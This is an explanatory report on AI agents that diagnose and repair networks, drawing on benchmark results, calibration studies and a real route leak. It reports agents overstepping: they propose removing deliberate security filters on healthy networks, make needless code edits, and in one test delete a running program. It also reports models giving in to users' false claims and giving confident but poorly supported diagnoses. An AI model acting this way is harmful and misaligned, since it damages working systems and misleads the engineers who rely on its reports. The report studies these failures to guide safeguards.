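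The researchers also built networks in three sizes, averaging 11, 27 and 101 devices. The agents detected faults about as well in the larger networks, because the symptoms were still visible, but were less accurate at locating faults and identifying their root causes. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also processed nearly twice as much text. Many company networks are far larger than 101 devices.

Because NIKA relies on emulation, it cannot reproduce faults that appear only at high speeds or on specialised hardware. It also does not test repairs.

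### SADE: a fixed order of checks

Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *SADE*, tested whether an agent would do better with a set procedure, which they based on training material for engineers from the equipment maker Cisco. Their agent works in four stages:

1. It pings between every pair of machines and treats any loss or refusal as a possible symptom.
2. If it finds no symptom, it scans the whole network in a fixed order: links, addresses and packet filters first, then routing protocols, then individual machines, and finally services.
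3. It uses an index to match each symptom to a family of faults. A missing OSPF neighbour, for example, could mean a dead link or a routing mistake, so the agent checks the interface before choosing.
4. It opens an instruction file for that family, which lists the possible faults, the commands that would confirm each one, and when to stop.

The procedure makes the agent collect evidence before it decides on a cause and prevents it from declaring the network healthy based on the pings alone.

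Tseng and colleagues compared three agents on 523 NIKA incidents from networks they had not used during development. The first, SADE, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, used the same model without SADE's procedure, instruction files or scanning scripts. The third, NIKA's own agent, ran on GPT-5 and followed ReAct, a basic form of the loop in the payroll example.

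They scored root causes with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's named causes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true causes that it named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When an incident has one true cause, an agent that names only that cause has an F1 of 1. If it also names one wrong cause, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.67. If it names the true cause and nine wrong ones, its F1 falls to 0.18. An average F1 of 0.77 therefore does not mean that the agent was right 77% of the time.

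SADE scored 0.77, Claude Code 0.55 and the ReAct agent 0.40. SADE and Claude Code used the same model, so the 22-point difference between them comes from SADE's procedure and its supporting files. SADE failed to submit an answer within the 20-turn limit in 22 incidents, and Claude Code failed to do so in 80.

One incident shows why the order of checks matters. A packet filter on a single router in a data centre was blocking BGP messages. The network had spare paths, so all 70 of SADE's pings got through. SADE then ran a full scan, found the filter and submitted the correct cause. The ReAct agent concluded that a user's machine had a wrong DNS setting (DNS turns names into addresses). It never inspected a router, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as "anchored on DNS, never falsified". Claude Code kept widening its search but ran out of turns before reaching the filter.

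SADE's advantage may shrink on other networks. Its instruction files are organised around the faults in the benchmark, and 36 of the 54 issue types appeared in the incidents that Tseng and colleagues used to develop the agent. A production network will eventually have a fault that no file describes. The agent also submits a diagnosis as soon as the evidence matches one fault in a file, so it may overlook another fault present at the same time.

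Tseng and colleagues also found that NIKA's software sometimes fails to install the intended fault. In 39 development runs, SADE got the lowest possible grade 17 times. When the researchers made sure that each fault was present, it got the top grade in all 39. They did not check all 523 test incidents by hand, so some apparent wrong answers may be failures of the benchmark, and the same could be true of GPT-5's earlier scores.

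### Scores from newer models

Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two papers from mid-2026 tested some of them.

In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) moved NIKA's faults to an emulated network of 1,191 devices. They used F1 to score the list of devices that each agent blamed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.672 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41. These scores are not comparable with SADE's 0.77, which was for identifying causes instead of devices and came from different incidents.

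Hè argues that a language model should not do this reasoning at all. In the proposed system, the model only translates configurations and other records into logical rules. Another component searches the network's records for cases that contradict each rule. A solver, a conventional program that works out what the rules imply, then looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the symptoms. With this tool, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 0.757. On the hardest incidents, where the symptom appeared far from its cause, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.82.

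With the search for contradictions, the rules agreed with 97.4% of network behaviour that had not been used to build them. The model still wrote plausible rules without the search, but agreement fell to 41%.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 126 root-cause tasks based on real maintenance cases, with recorded output from several manufacturers' devices. An answer counted as correct only if it named every fault, with the right device and component. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got 47.6% of the tasks right, while human experts got 81.0% and took 40 to 60 minutes per task.

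The agents had particular trouble with interfaces that someone had shut down, although this fault is simple and visible in a status table. None of the four agents solved more than 11% of the tasks on interface and link faults. The 28 tasks with shut-down interfaces contained 60 of them in total, so an agent that stopped after finding one would often have failed.

Codex also did worse when it had only indirect evidence. In 19 tasks, it got 36.8% right when the command that would have shown the fault directly was unavailable, and 73.7% when the researchers made direct evidence available. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 73.7% either way, so not every agent has this weakness.

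Correct diagnoses did not always come from sound investigations. Codex had collected all the evidence the experts considered necessary in only 13 of its 60 correct diagnoses. Yan and colleagues counted only the specific commands on the experts' list, which may be too strict, but a reviewer would still have struggled to tell many of the correct diagnoses from lucky guesses. A well-supported report can also miss the root cause. At one company, reports by *Diviner* (2026) scored 80% on average for how well the evidence supported their claims, but the system named the exact root cause in only 45% of cases.

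### How much to trust "90% confident"

An agent can attach a confidence level to its diagnosis, but a high level is a sound basis for letting it act only if the levels are calibrated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that an agent is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of 50 diagnoses and 30 are correct, its accuracy is 60% and it is badly overconfident.

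An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an engineer find its wrong diagnoses. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every diagnosis. It is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong diagnoses get the same score as its right ones. A more useful agent would report 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The more useful agent, if it is also right 70% of the time, scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.03.

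Most of the research on models' stated confidence does not involve networks, but it gives good reasons for caution:

- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct. But confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question, and on one easy task the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when they were right 92.0% of the time.
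- In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested. The scores helped to rank answers but could not serve as probabilities without correction. The paper also cites a survey that found stated confidence becoming more inflated as the model's context grows. That is a concern for network diagnosis, where GPT-5 averaged 28 tool calls per NIKA incident.
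- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trusted an answer more when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero for the user's answers and as high as 60% for the model's own.

Confident wording is no better a guide. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama 3.1 models. The paper is mainly about how people rely too much on such answers.

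One study, *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026), did look at confidence in root-cause analysis. It built an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers. An early version asked the model for its confidence, but the answers were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. The researchers replaced these answers with a fixed rule based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks, that contributed. If every call succeeded and at least two kinds of source contributed, the label was "Very High".

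The rule is consistent, but it measures how smoothly the investigation went, not whether the diagnosis is right. Senja and colleagues tested ten scenarios, and reviewers rated two of the diagnoses only partly correct, yet the rule gives both "Very High". It gives only "High" to three others in which some tool calls failed, though reviewers rated all three fully correct. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a flawed diagnosis can get a high label.

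Several engineers who reviewed ARGUS's reports ignored the confidence label or thought it was harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several engineers suggested a better rule, under which gaps in the evidence can lower the label but nothing can raise it above what the evidence supports.

An operator can measure calibration on its own network by recording the agent's stated confidence in each diagnosis and later checking the diagnosis against the cause that engineers confirmed. This takes a fair number of incidents, and a new model or a changed set of tools may invalidate the old results. Even when the agent is well calibrated, how much confidence it needs before it acts depends on the damage a wrong action would do.

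### Trying to prove the diagnosis wrong

A better safeguard is to make the agent name rival causes and test its explanation against them before it proposes a change. To find a shared cause, it can list what the affected devices or sessions have in common, such as a link, a power supply or a recent configuration change. A dependency graph, which records what relies on what, can supply this list without a language model. Bilal and colleagues suggest that agents should complement such methods, not replace them.

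The agent should then write down what it would expect to find under each cause. For the dropped BGP session, the predictions might look like this:

| Possible cause | Interface log | Processor load | Other BGP sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping link | Down and up messages, starting before the session dropped | Rises after the first link failure | Sessions on other links stay up |
| Overload from another task | No link failures | High for minutes before the drop | Several may drop |
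| New packet filter blocking BGP | No link failures | Normal before the drop | Only sessions that match the filter drop |

A test is useful when the competing explanations predict different results. Checking whether the processor is busy is a poor test because either a flapping link or an overload would make it busy. Reading the interface log is a much better test, and it changes nothing on the router. Reading the packet filter would then distinguish the third cause from the other two.

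Before running the test, the agent should state which result would refute its diagnosis. Here it could write, "If the log shows no link failure in the five minutes before the session dropped, the flapping link did not cause the drop." Writing this down first makes it harder for the agent to explain away a result that contradicts its diagnosis. It also exposes vague diagnoses, because an agent whose diagnosis is only "link unstable" will struggle to name a result that would refute it.

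Ordinary code can enforce part of this. Senja and colleagues' software rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for its type of alert and returns a list of what is missing. A network operator could add a rule that rejects any diagnosis that lacks a rival cause, a completed test or a refuting result. Code can check that these entries exist and that the log contains a link failure at the stated time. A person, or perhaps a second model that receives the evidence without the first model's conclusion, can judge whether the rival causes are good ones, which code cannot easily do.

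The true cause may not be on the list. In the BGP example, 60% of past drops had some cause other than overload or a flapping link. If the results match none of the predictions, the agent should add new causes and test again instead of choosing the closest match on the list.

Sometimes no read-only test can distinguish between the remaining causes. Hè notes that a relationship between a fault and a symptom is only a correlation until someone varies one factor at a time in a controlled experiment. On a production router, that experiment requires a write, so the agent should not treat shutting down the suspect link "to see whether the processor recovers" as another diagnostic step. An engineer can run the experiment on an emulated copy of the network, or the agent can report the causes it could not rule out, with the evidence for each.

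## Getting the agent to conclude that nothing is wrong

Often there is no network fault for the agent to diagnose. A user may report a network failure when the problem is an expired password, or a link may fail for a minute and recover before anyone looks. In such cases, the agent should conclude that the network is healthy and close the ticket without changing anything. Reporting a fault in a healthy network is called over-diagnosis, and an agent with write access may then try to repair something that works.

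### FaulT-Bench: 200 tickets, 120 of them wrong

*FaulT-Bench*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests this directly. Five of its six developers also built SADE, the agent with the fixed order of checks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios on each of eight emulated networks, which range from 4 to 32 devices. The developers rebuilt five of the networks from practice labs that engineers had published online, and took three from NIKA. The scenarios are of four kinds:

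- In 80, the network has a real fault and the ticket describes it accurately.
- In 72, the network is healthy and the ticket reports a fault that does not exist.
- In 24, the fault is real but the ticket names a healthy device as the source.
- In 24, the fault is real but the ticket gives the wrong cause, such as a failed link when a route is missing.

The benchmark's software confirms that each fault has taken effect before the agent starts. The agent receives the ticket, an overview of the devices and their connections, and 22 tools. It has 20 turns to report whether anything is wrong, identify the faulty device and root cause, and propose a fix. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compares the agent's answer with the correct one. Accuracy makes up 70% of the outcome score and the quality of the explanation 30%.

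The researchers ran SADE, Claude Code and the ReAct agent three times on every scenario, for a total of 1,800 runs. The agents used the same models as in the SADE study. The scores below exclude runs that ended without an answer.

| Ticket | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| Wrong device | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Wrong cause | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
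| No fault exists | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

A wrong device or cause in the ticket did little harm because a real fault leaves evidence, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and the agents dropped the reporter's theory once they found it. But an agent that assumes there is a fault behind every ticket can also do well on these scenarios, because they all contain one. Testing whether an agent checks that the fault exists requires a ticket about a healthy network.

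On the healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 51 of the 210 runs it answered (24%), ReAct in 33 of 209 (16%) and Claude Code in 21 of 198 (11%). The combined rate was 17%.

### How the agents found faults that were not there

The logs show that the agents usually began correctly, by testing the reported symptom and finding that it was absent. Then they kept looking until they found something real but harmless, and submitted that as the root cause.

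Suppose a ticket reports that the branch office cannot reach the payroll server. The agent pings the server from the branch and gets a reply every time, but it keeps investigating. It reads the packet filters and finds one that the company deliberately set up to block the branch from the finance department's file server. The agent names this filter as the root cause, and the proposed repair would remove a security rule.

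The more checks an agent runs, the more likely it is to find a harmless oddity. If each check has a 2% chance of revealing one, an agent that runs ten checks has an 18% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98^10), and an agent that runs 50 has a 64% chance.

This helps explain why the agent with the most diagnostic skills raised the most false alarms on these tickets. According to Tseng and colleagues, the scripts in SADE's full scan flag any firewall rule that drops packets and any interface with unusual traffic limits, either of which may be deliberate. Each NIKA incident used to develop SADE was supposed to have a fault, so searching harder was always the right response to a clean result. SADE has a rule for stopping when it finds a fault but no equally clear rule for stopping when it doesn't.

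On the healthy networks, the judge gave SADE the highest reasoning score of the three agents, 0.933 out of 1, partly because its logs supported its statements. A reviewer who checked only whether each statement was true could therefore easily approve a needless repair.

### Six versions of one ticket

The researchers also rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways, left the networks unchanged, and ran each agent twice on every version. In one ticket, four PCs supposedly lose contact at random, for a few seconds, with their gateway, the router that connects them to other networks. In fact, the gateway answers every ping and its interface is stable.

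The table describes the six versions of this ticket, with results for all 72 tickets of each type. Over-diagnosis is the share of answered runs that reported a fault.

| Version | What the reporter writes | Over-diagnosis | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Technical language, addresses, and a suspicion that router4's interface is flapping | 17% | 5% |
| Definite | Everyday language, certain that the router port is failing, wants it fixed or restarted | 16% | 9% |
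| Definite, certainty removed | The same symptom and address, but unsure what is wrong | 35% | 19% |
| Certainty and identifiers removed | As above, without addresses or machine names | 47% | 22% |
| Hesitant | Everyday language, apologetic, no suspected cause | 31% | 11% |
| Hesitant, made confident | The same facts in a demanding tone | 28% | 13% |

Here a vague report did more damage than a confident false one, although research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would suggest that the confident one does the most. An agent can test the claim that a particular router port keeps failing by reading the port's status, and a stable port is evidence against the claim. If the reporter writes only that "something" near the router must be going wrong, no single reading can refute it, so the agent has no obvious point at which to stop looking. The two hesitant versions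 show that tone alone made little difference.

The rise from 16% to 35% may have a second cause, because the researchers made the tickets less certain and also removed the request for a specific repair. Most of the rise came from Claude Code, whose over-diagnosis went from 7% on the definite tickets to 51% on the unsure ones and 74% on those with no identifier. SADE's went from 20% to 28% to 34%, and ReAct's from 20% to 32% to 45%. SADE was the worst of the three on standard tickets but the best on the vaguest ones, because its procedure gave it a starting point that those tickets lacked.

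Vague tickets also cost more. Claude Code averaged 30 tool calls on tickets without identifiers, compared with 13 on accurate reports of real faults. Across the whole study, 9% of runs ended without an answer, but they accounted for 23% of the $1,525 total cost.

### From false alarms to needless repairs

If an agent handles 100 tickets, 20 of them false, and acts on every diagnosis, it would make three or four needless repairs at a 17% over-diagnosis rate (20 × 0.17 = 3.4). At 47%, it would make about nine (20 × 0.47 = 9.4), assuming it always reaches an answer. If it instead gives up on 22% of the false tickets, as the agents did on the vaguest version, it would make about seven needless repairs and leave four or five tickets unresolved.

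In the gateway example, a needless restart of the router's interface would briefly cut off four people whose connection was working. The next ping would succeed, as it would have before the restart, so the operator might well record a successful repair.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The researchers wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, so the work does not show how many tickets in a production queue are false. The emulated networks were small and newly started, whereas a production network may have years of forgotten rules and old error counts for an agent to blame. Developers have since released stronger models than the two tested. The agents only proposed repairs, so the benchmark did not measure damage. It also used the vague wording only on healthy networks, so it did not measure how often a vague ticket makes an agent miss a real fault.

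### Whether models reject false premises

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer, including some with false premises. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and reasoning training made models an average of 24% worse at declining.

Later results vary widely between models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. BullshitBench v2 consists of 100 nonsense questions in fields such as software and medicine. Arena tested over 80 models on it and found Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models far ahead of the rest. petergpt's May 2026 update to *BullshitBench v2* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly objected to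 only 34 of the questions.

A newer model can be less willing to decline a question. In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Small models need particular care when operators use them to keep network data on their own machines. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises.

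A model may also recognise a false claim and still go along with it when given a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% when they were inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so this was a harsher test than most tickets, but a request such as "please restart the gateway" puts a model in a similar position.

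Stating the doubtful claim openly may help. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one small model with the same falsehoods phrased in different ways. The model gave wrong answers to 18 of 25 prompts that took the falsehood for granted, but to only 3 of 25 that stated it as a premise. A prompt could say "The reporter believes that the gateway is flapping" instead of "Fix the flapping gateway", which takes the fault for granted.

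Just asking a model whether a question makes sense is a weaker remedy. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), small open models mostly labelled the questions they were given as sound, even when they weren't. A network agent has an advantage because it can check the state of the network.

### What happens when the agent can act

The closest test of whether agents act on false reports comes from programming. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

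The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

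Telling the agents to reproduce the bug was not enough to prevent unnecessary changes. Under that instruction, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of cases, almost as often as under the last instruction (81.0%), but it still made many more unnecessary changes. It held back more often when the instructions made "no change" an acceptable result. More thinking time made no significant difference to GPT-5.4 mini.

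But the option to report that the bug was gone also led Sonnet 4.6 to leave more faulty code unchanged. In 150 other cases, where an earlier repair had failed and the code still needed work, it wrongly made no changes 70.7% of the time with the plain bug report and 81.3% of the time with the added option. A network agent could make the same mistake after an engineer has repaired one of two faulty links. An operator who adds a "no fault found" option should therefore test the agent on partly repaired faults as well as healthy networks.

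### Closing a ticket with "no fault found"

The agent's submission form should offer "no fault found" alongside "fault found" and "more detail needed", and the instructions should treat all three as successful results. The agent can then handle each ticket in this order:

1. Restate the ticket as a claim about a particular machine, destination and time, without assuming that the claim is true.
2. Ask the reporter for any of these that are missing. "Which computer were you using, what were you trying to open, and when did it last fail?" is a question that a non-technical user can answer.
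3. Write down what the telemetry would show if the claim were true.
4. Repeat the failed action from the reporter's machine or somewhere close to it, with the same kind of traffic. A successful ping does not prove that the payroll program works.
5. Read the logs and counters for the reported period on every device along the path, in both directions, and look for recent configuration changes.
6. Treat anything unusual as a possible cause only if it affects that path, was present when the trouble occurred and could produce the reported symptom. Record other oddities separately and leave them alone.

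If the agent finds nothing in steps 4 and 5 that meets the conditions in step 6, it can close the ticket. If it could not complete a check, perhaps because a log no longer covers the period, the result is inconclusive and the agent should hand the case to a person.

*FaulT-Bench* gave its agents tools to query the network but no way to question the reporter, so it did not test step 2. An agent should ask early because removing the identifiers raised over-diagnosis from 35% to 47%, and a question takes much less work than 30 tool calls. It should still run its basic checks while it waits, because a vague report can be the first sign of a large outage.

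The checks also have to be good at finding real faults. Of the same 100 tickets, 80 report real faults. If the checks catch 95% of those, the other four will pass as healthy along with the 20 false reports, so one in six of the tickets the agent closes (4 out of 24) will be a real problem. If the checks catch 99%, that falls to about one in 26.

Intermittent faults are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the gateway really does fail ten times a day for five seconds each time. A 20-second ping test has only about a 0.3% chance of overlapping with a failure, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the gateway is healthy. An hour of pings would catch at least one failure about 35% of the time. The router's log is better evidence because it should show whether the interface went down at any point in the day. The emulated networks had no such history, so an agent in the benchmark could correctly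 conclude that nothing was wrong after a short test that would be inadequate in production.

An interface can also stay up while a switch between it and the PCs fails. All four PCs supposedly lose the gateway at the same moment, so the agent should check any switch they share.

The closing record should let an engineer check the conclusion without repeating the investigation. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computing services, recommends an "evidence ledger" that separates facts, inferences and recommendations. For the gateway ticket, it might look like this:

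```
Claim:      PC11 to PC14 lose the gateway for seconds at a time,
            4 December, 09:00 to 15:00
Facts:      router4 interface: no change of state since 12 November
            (router log, read 15:20)
            shared switch: no port changes on 4 December
            (switch log, read 15:21)
            3,600 pings from PC11, 14:15 to 15:15: none lost
Inference:  no sign that the router or switch caused the interruptions
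Also seen:  old filter rule on router4; does not match this traffic
Recommend:  no change; ask the reporter to note the time if it recurs
Reopen if:  anyone reports a new interruption with a time
```

The inference covers only the devices and period that the agent checked. The users may still have a real problem, such as a program that freezes on all four PCs, and the reply to them should allow for that possibility.

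Some people who report a problem will dispute the agent's finding, and models tend to back down. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. The software around a network agent can guard against this by reopening a ticket only when there is something new to check, such as the time of another failure, an error message or a second person with the same complaint. If someone only repeats the original claim more forcefully, a human should reply.

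## Testing a proposed change before it reaches the device

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still write a bad repair. It may find that a route filter is cutting off a branch office, but write a new filter that accepts routes it should block, or correct only one of two routers that need the same edit. A dry run can catch such mistakes. In a dry run, the agent or the software around it works out what the change would do without applying it to the production device.

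### How often repairs break something else

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) measured how often models make these mistakes. Its benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 faulty configurations for networks of 20 to 754 routers. For each one, the researchers started with a working configuration and recorded its behaviour as a list of statements, 12,700 on average. A statement might say that one router can reach a certain block of addresses, cannot reach it, or reaches it only through a particular third router. The researchers then introduced one to eight faults from a library of 27. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the configuration lines and made 6.8% of the statements false, rising to nearly half of the statements in the worst case.

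The model received a map of the network, the faulty configurations and the list of false statements. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write the edits. The researchers then simulated the edited network in Batfish, an open-source program that calculates how a set of routers would forward traffic, and compared the result with the original list.

They calculated two scores:

fix score = fixed ÷ (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)

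regression rate = newly broken ÷ (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)

Suppose the faults make 100 statements false. The repair makes 80 of them true again, leaves 20 false, and makes 25 others false that were true before. In total, the faults and the repair made 125 statements false, so the fix score is 80 ÷ 125 = 64% and the regression rate is 25 ÷ 125 = 20%. The number of false statements has fallen from 100 to 45, but 25 of those 45 were true until the agent changed the network.

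The regression rate is not the share of working behaviour that the repair broke. In an average Cornetto network, 25 new violations would be about 0.2% of the statements that had been true before the repair. A low rate also doesn't show that a model repairs networks well, because a model that makes no edits causes no new violations. GPT-OSS-20B had a regression rate of only 2.0%, but its fix score was 1.7%.

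Protogeros and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows five of them, with the share of cases that each repaired completely and without regressions.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

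GPT-5.2 fixed the most cases, but it fully repaired only about three more than Claude 4.5 Opus (59 versus 56), and its regression rate was more than twice as high. Opus would probably have been the better choice of the two for an agent with write access.

Better diagnoses tended to go with better repairs, but in a cluster of cases the models described the faults well and still failed to fix them. The models also tended to stop early. In networks with more faults, the faults they named were slightly more likely to be real, but they found a smaller share of the faults present.

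All nine models date from 2025, and each had to write its repair in one go, with no way to test it. Newer agents that can test their work do much better, though on a different task. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 configuration jobs on emulated networks that ran real manufacturers' router software. The agents had up to 20 turns to inspect the routers, change them, run tests and correct mistakes. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed every test on 85.2% of the jobs. More than half of DeepSeek agents' actions were checks on the network, not counting the turns in which they fetched configurations or submitted their work.

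The 85.2% is not comparable with Cornetto's 25.5% because Liu and colleagues' jobs, built from manuals, tutorials and practice labs, stated what the agent should configure. The agent did not have to find hidden faults among thousands of lines. Even so, the best agent failed about one job in seven. In another 12% of runs, it reached a correct configuration but ran out of turns before submitting it. On a production network, an agent that does not recognise a finished repair may keep making changes.

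### Harm during the repair

Cornetto tests only the finished configuration. An agent that shut down an interface, tried several edits and turned the interface back on could get a perfect score, even though the interface's users would have lost their connection in the meantime.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checks the network after every command. A run counts as safe only if the network satisfies the task's constraints at every check, so one violation makes the whole run unsafe even if the network works at the end.

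The benchmark covers planning capacity in a data centre, repairing routing in a small emulated network, and repairing the access rules between programs in Kubernetes. On large, realistic sets of problems, the agents' average performance was between 13% and 38%. They ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so those percentages are out of date, but the mistakes are still worth testing for. One model assigned wrong addresses while repairing a router and broke working connections. Another deleted a running program while trying to repair an access rule.

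The safety score penalises a change that fails to help, even if it does no damage. This is reasonable in production, where an unnecessary write is itself a risk, but it means a low score does not show how often an agent caused an outage.

Small tests can also miss a dangerous agent. Two agents had similar correctness and safety scores on 150 Kubernetes problems, but on 2,000 problems one was noticeably less safe. If an agent is safe half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 problems and about 2 points with 2,000. An operator who tests an agent on 20 changes will learn very little about rare failures.

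A dry run can miss temporary harm. Suppose an agent plans to delete a route filter and then add its replacement. The finished configuration may be fine, but the router has no filter until the second command takes effect. The test has to cover the commands in order unless the router applies them together.

### A change that deleted nine lines

*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes a real change that shows what the different forms of dry run can and cannot catch. Cloudflare runs data centres around the world that carry traffic for other companies' websites. It wanted its router in Miami to stop announcing the addresses of its Bogotá data centre, because traffic for Bogotá no longer needed to pass through Miami.

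A BGP router uses a route filter, also called an export policy, to decide which routes to announce to each neighbour. In simplified form, the rule in Miami was:

```
if    the route is on the Bogotá list
and   the route type is "internal"
then  announce it
```

Cloudflare's automation deleted the Bogotá list from nine such policies. This left:

```
if    the route type is "internal"
then  announce it
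```

On this router, "internal" includes every route that Cloudflare's routers pass to one another, even if Cloudflare first learned the route from another company. So instead of announcing fewer routes, the Miami router began announcing all the routes that Cloudflare shares across its internal network for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. These announcements, which engineers call a route leak, included routes to Meta, and other networks began sending Cloudflare traffic that it was never supposed to carry.

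The leak lasted 25 minutes and congested Cloudflare's links between Miami and Atlanta. At its peak, the company's firewall filters were discarding about 12 Gb/s of other networks' traffic. No language model was involved, but an agent asked to remove Bogotá from the filters could easily have written the same nine deletions. Herdes and Strickx do not list the tests that Cloudflare ran beforehand, so what each test would have shown is inferred from the configuration.

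### A printed plan

The simplest dry run is a description of what the agent intends to do. *Before You Let AI Touch Your Network, Do These 7 Things*, a checklist for network engineers, recommends using check mode in Ansible, a widely used automation tool, and plan mode in Claude Code and similar agents. Check mode reports what Ansible would change without changing it. In plan mode, the agent sets out its steps and waits before carrying them out.

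Reading an agent's plan can reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong router, misunderstood the request or included an unnecessary step. Producing the plan takes a few seconds, plus the time someone needs to read it. But if the agent writes the commands separately from the plan, they may differ from it. It is safer for the plan to contain the exact commands and for ordinary software to apply them unchanged.

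For the Miami router, the plan would have read something like "Stop announcing Bogotá's addresses to neighbours in Miami." Cloudflare wanted exactly that, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object.

### A line-by-line difference

A diff lists the lines that a change would add and remove. Ordinary code produces it in seconds by comparing two configurations, so it does not depend on the model's description. It is good at exposing stray edits, such as a change to an interface that the agent was not supposed to touch.

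A diff shows how a change alters the configuration text, not how it affects traffic. Cloudflare's diff contained nine deletions, all of the same list, and Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance". Each deleted line was a condition that limited the rule, so the router announced more, although most people would expect a deletion to make it announce less. A reviewer could have seen this only by reading the whole rule that remained.

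A small diff can have a large effect. In Cornetto, faults that changed less than 1% of the lines could alter almost half of a network's behaviour. The diff tool should therefore print the complete rule before and after the edit, even when only one line differs. Code can also check for edits known to be risky, such as removing a condition from a rule that accepts routes. After the leak, Cloudflare began adding an automatic check for empty or faulty terms in its routing policies.

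### The router's own validation

Many routers can hold a candidate configuration, a draft that has no effect until someone commits it. An agent can load its edits into the draft and have the router validate them. NETCONF has an operation for this, and the Junos equivalent is "commit check".

The router checks the draft with its own software, which is a much better test of syntax than a model's opinion. The check catches misspelled commands, settings that the device does not support and references to filters that do not exist. If the draft passes, the router can usually apply all the edits in one commit, which avoids a gap between deleting an old filter and adding a new one.

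Validation usually takes seconds, but the agent normally needs permission to edit the draft. On some devices all users share one draft, so an engineer who commits an unrelated edit could also put the agent's unfinished work into effect. The agent should lock the draft while using it and clear it afterwards. Its tools should also keep loading a change separate from committing it. Juniper's MCP server has a single tool that does both, so a model using it cannot stop between the two steps.

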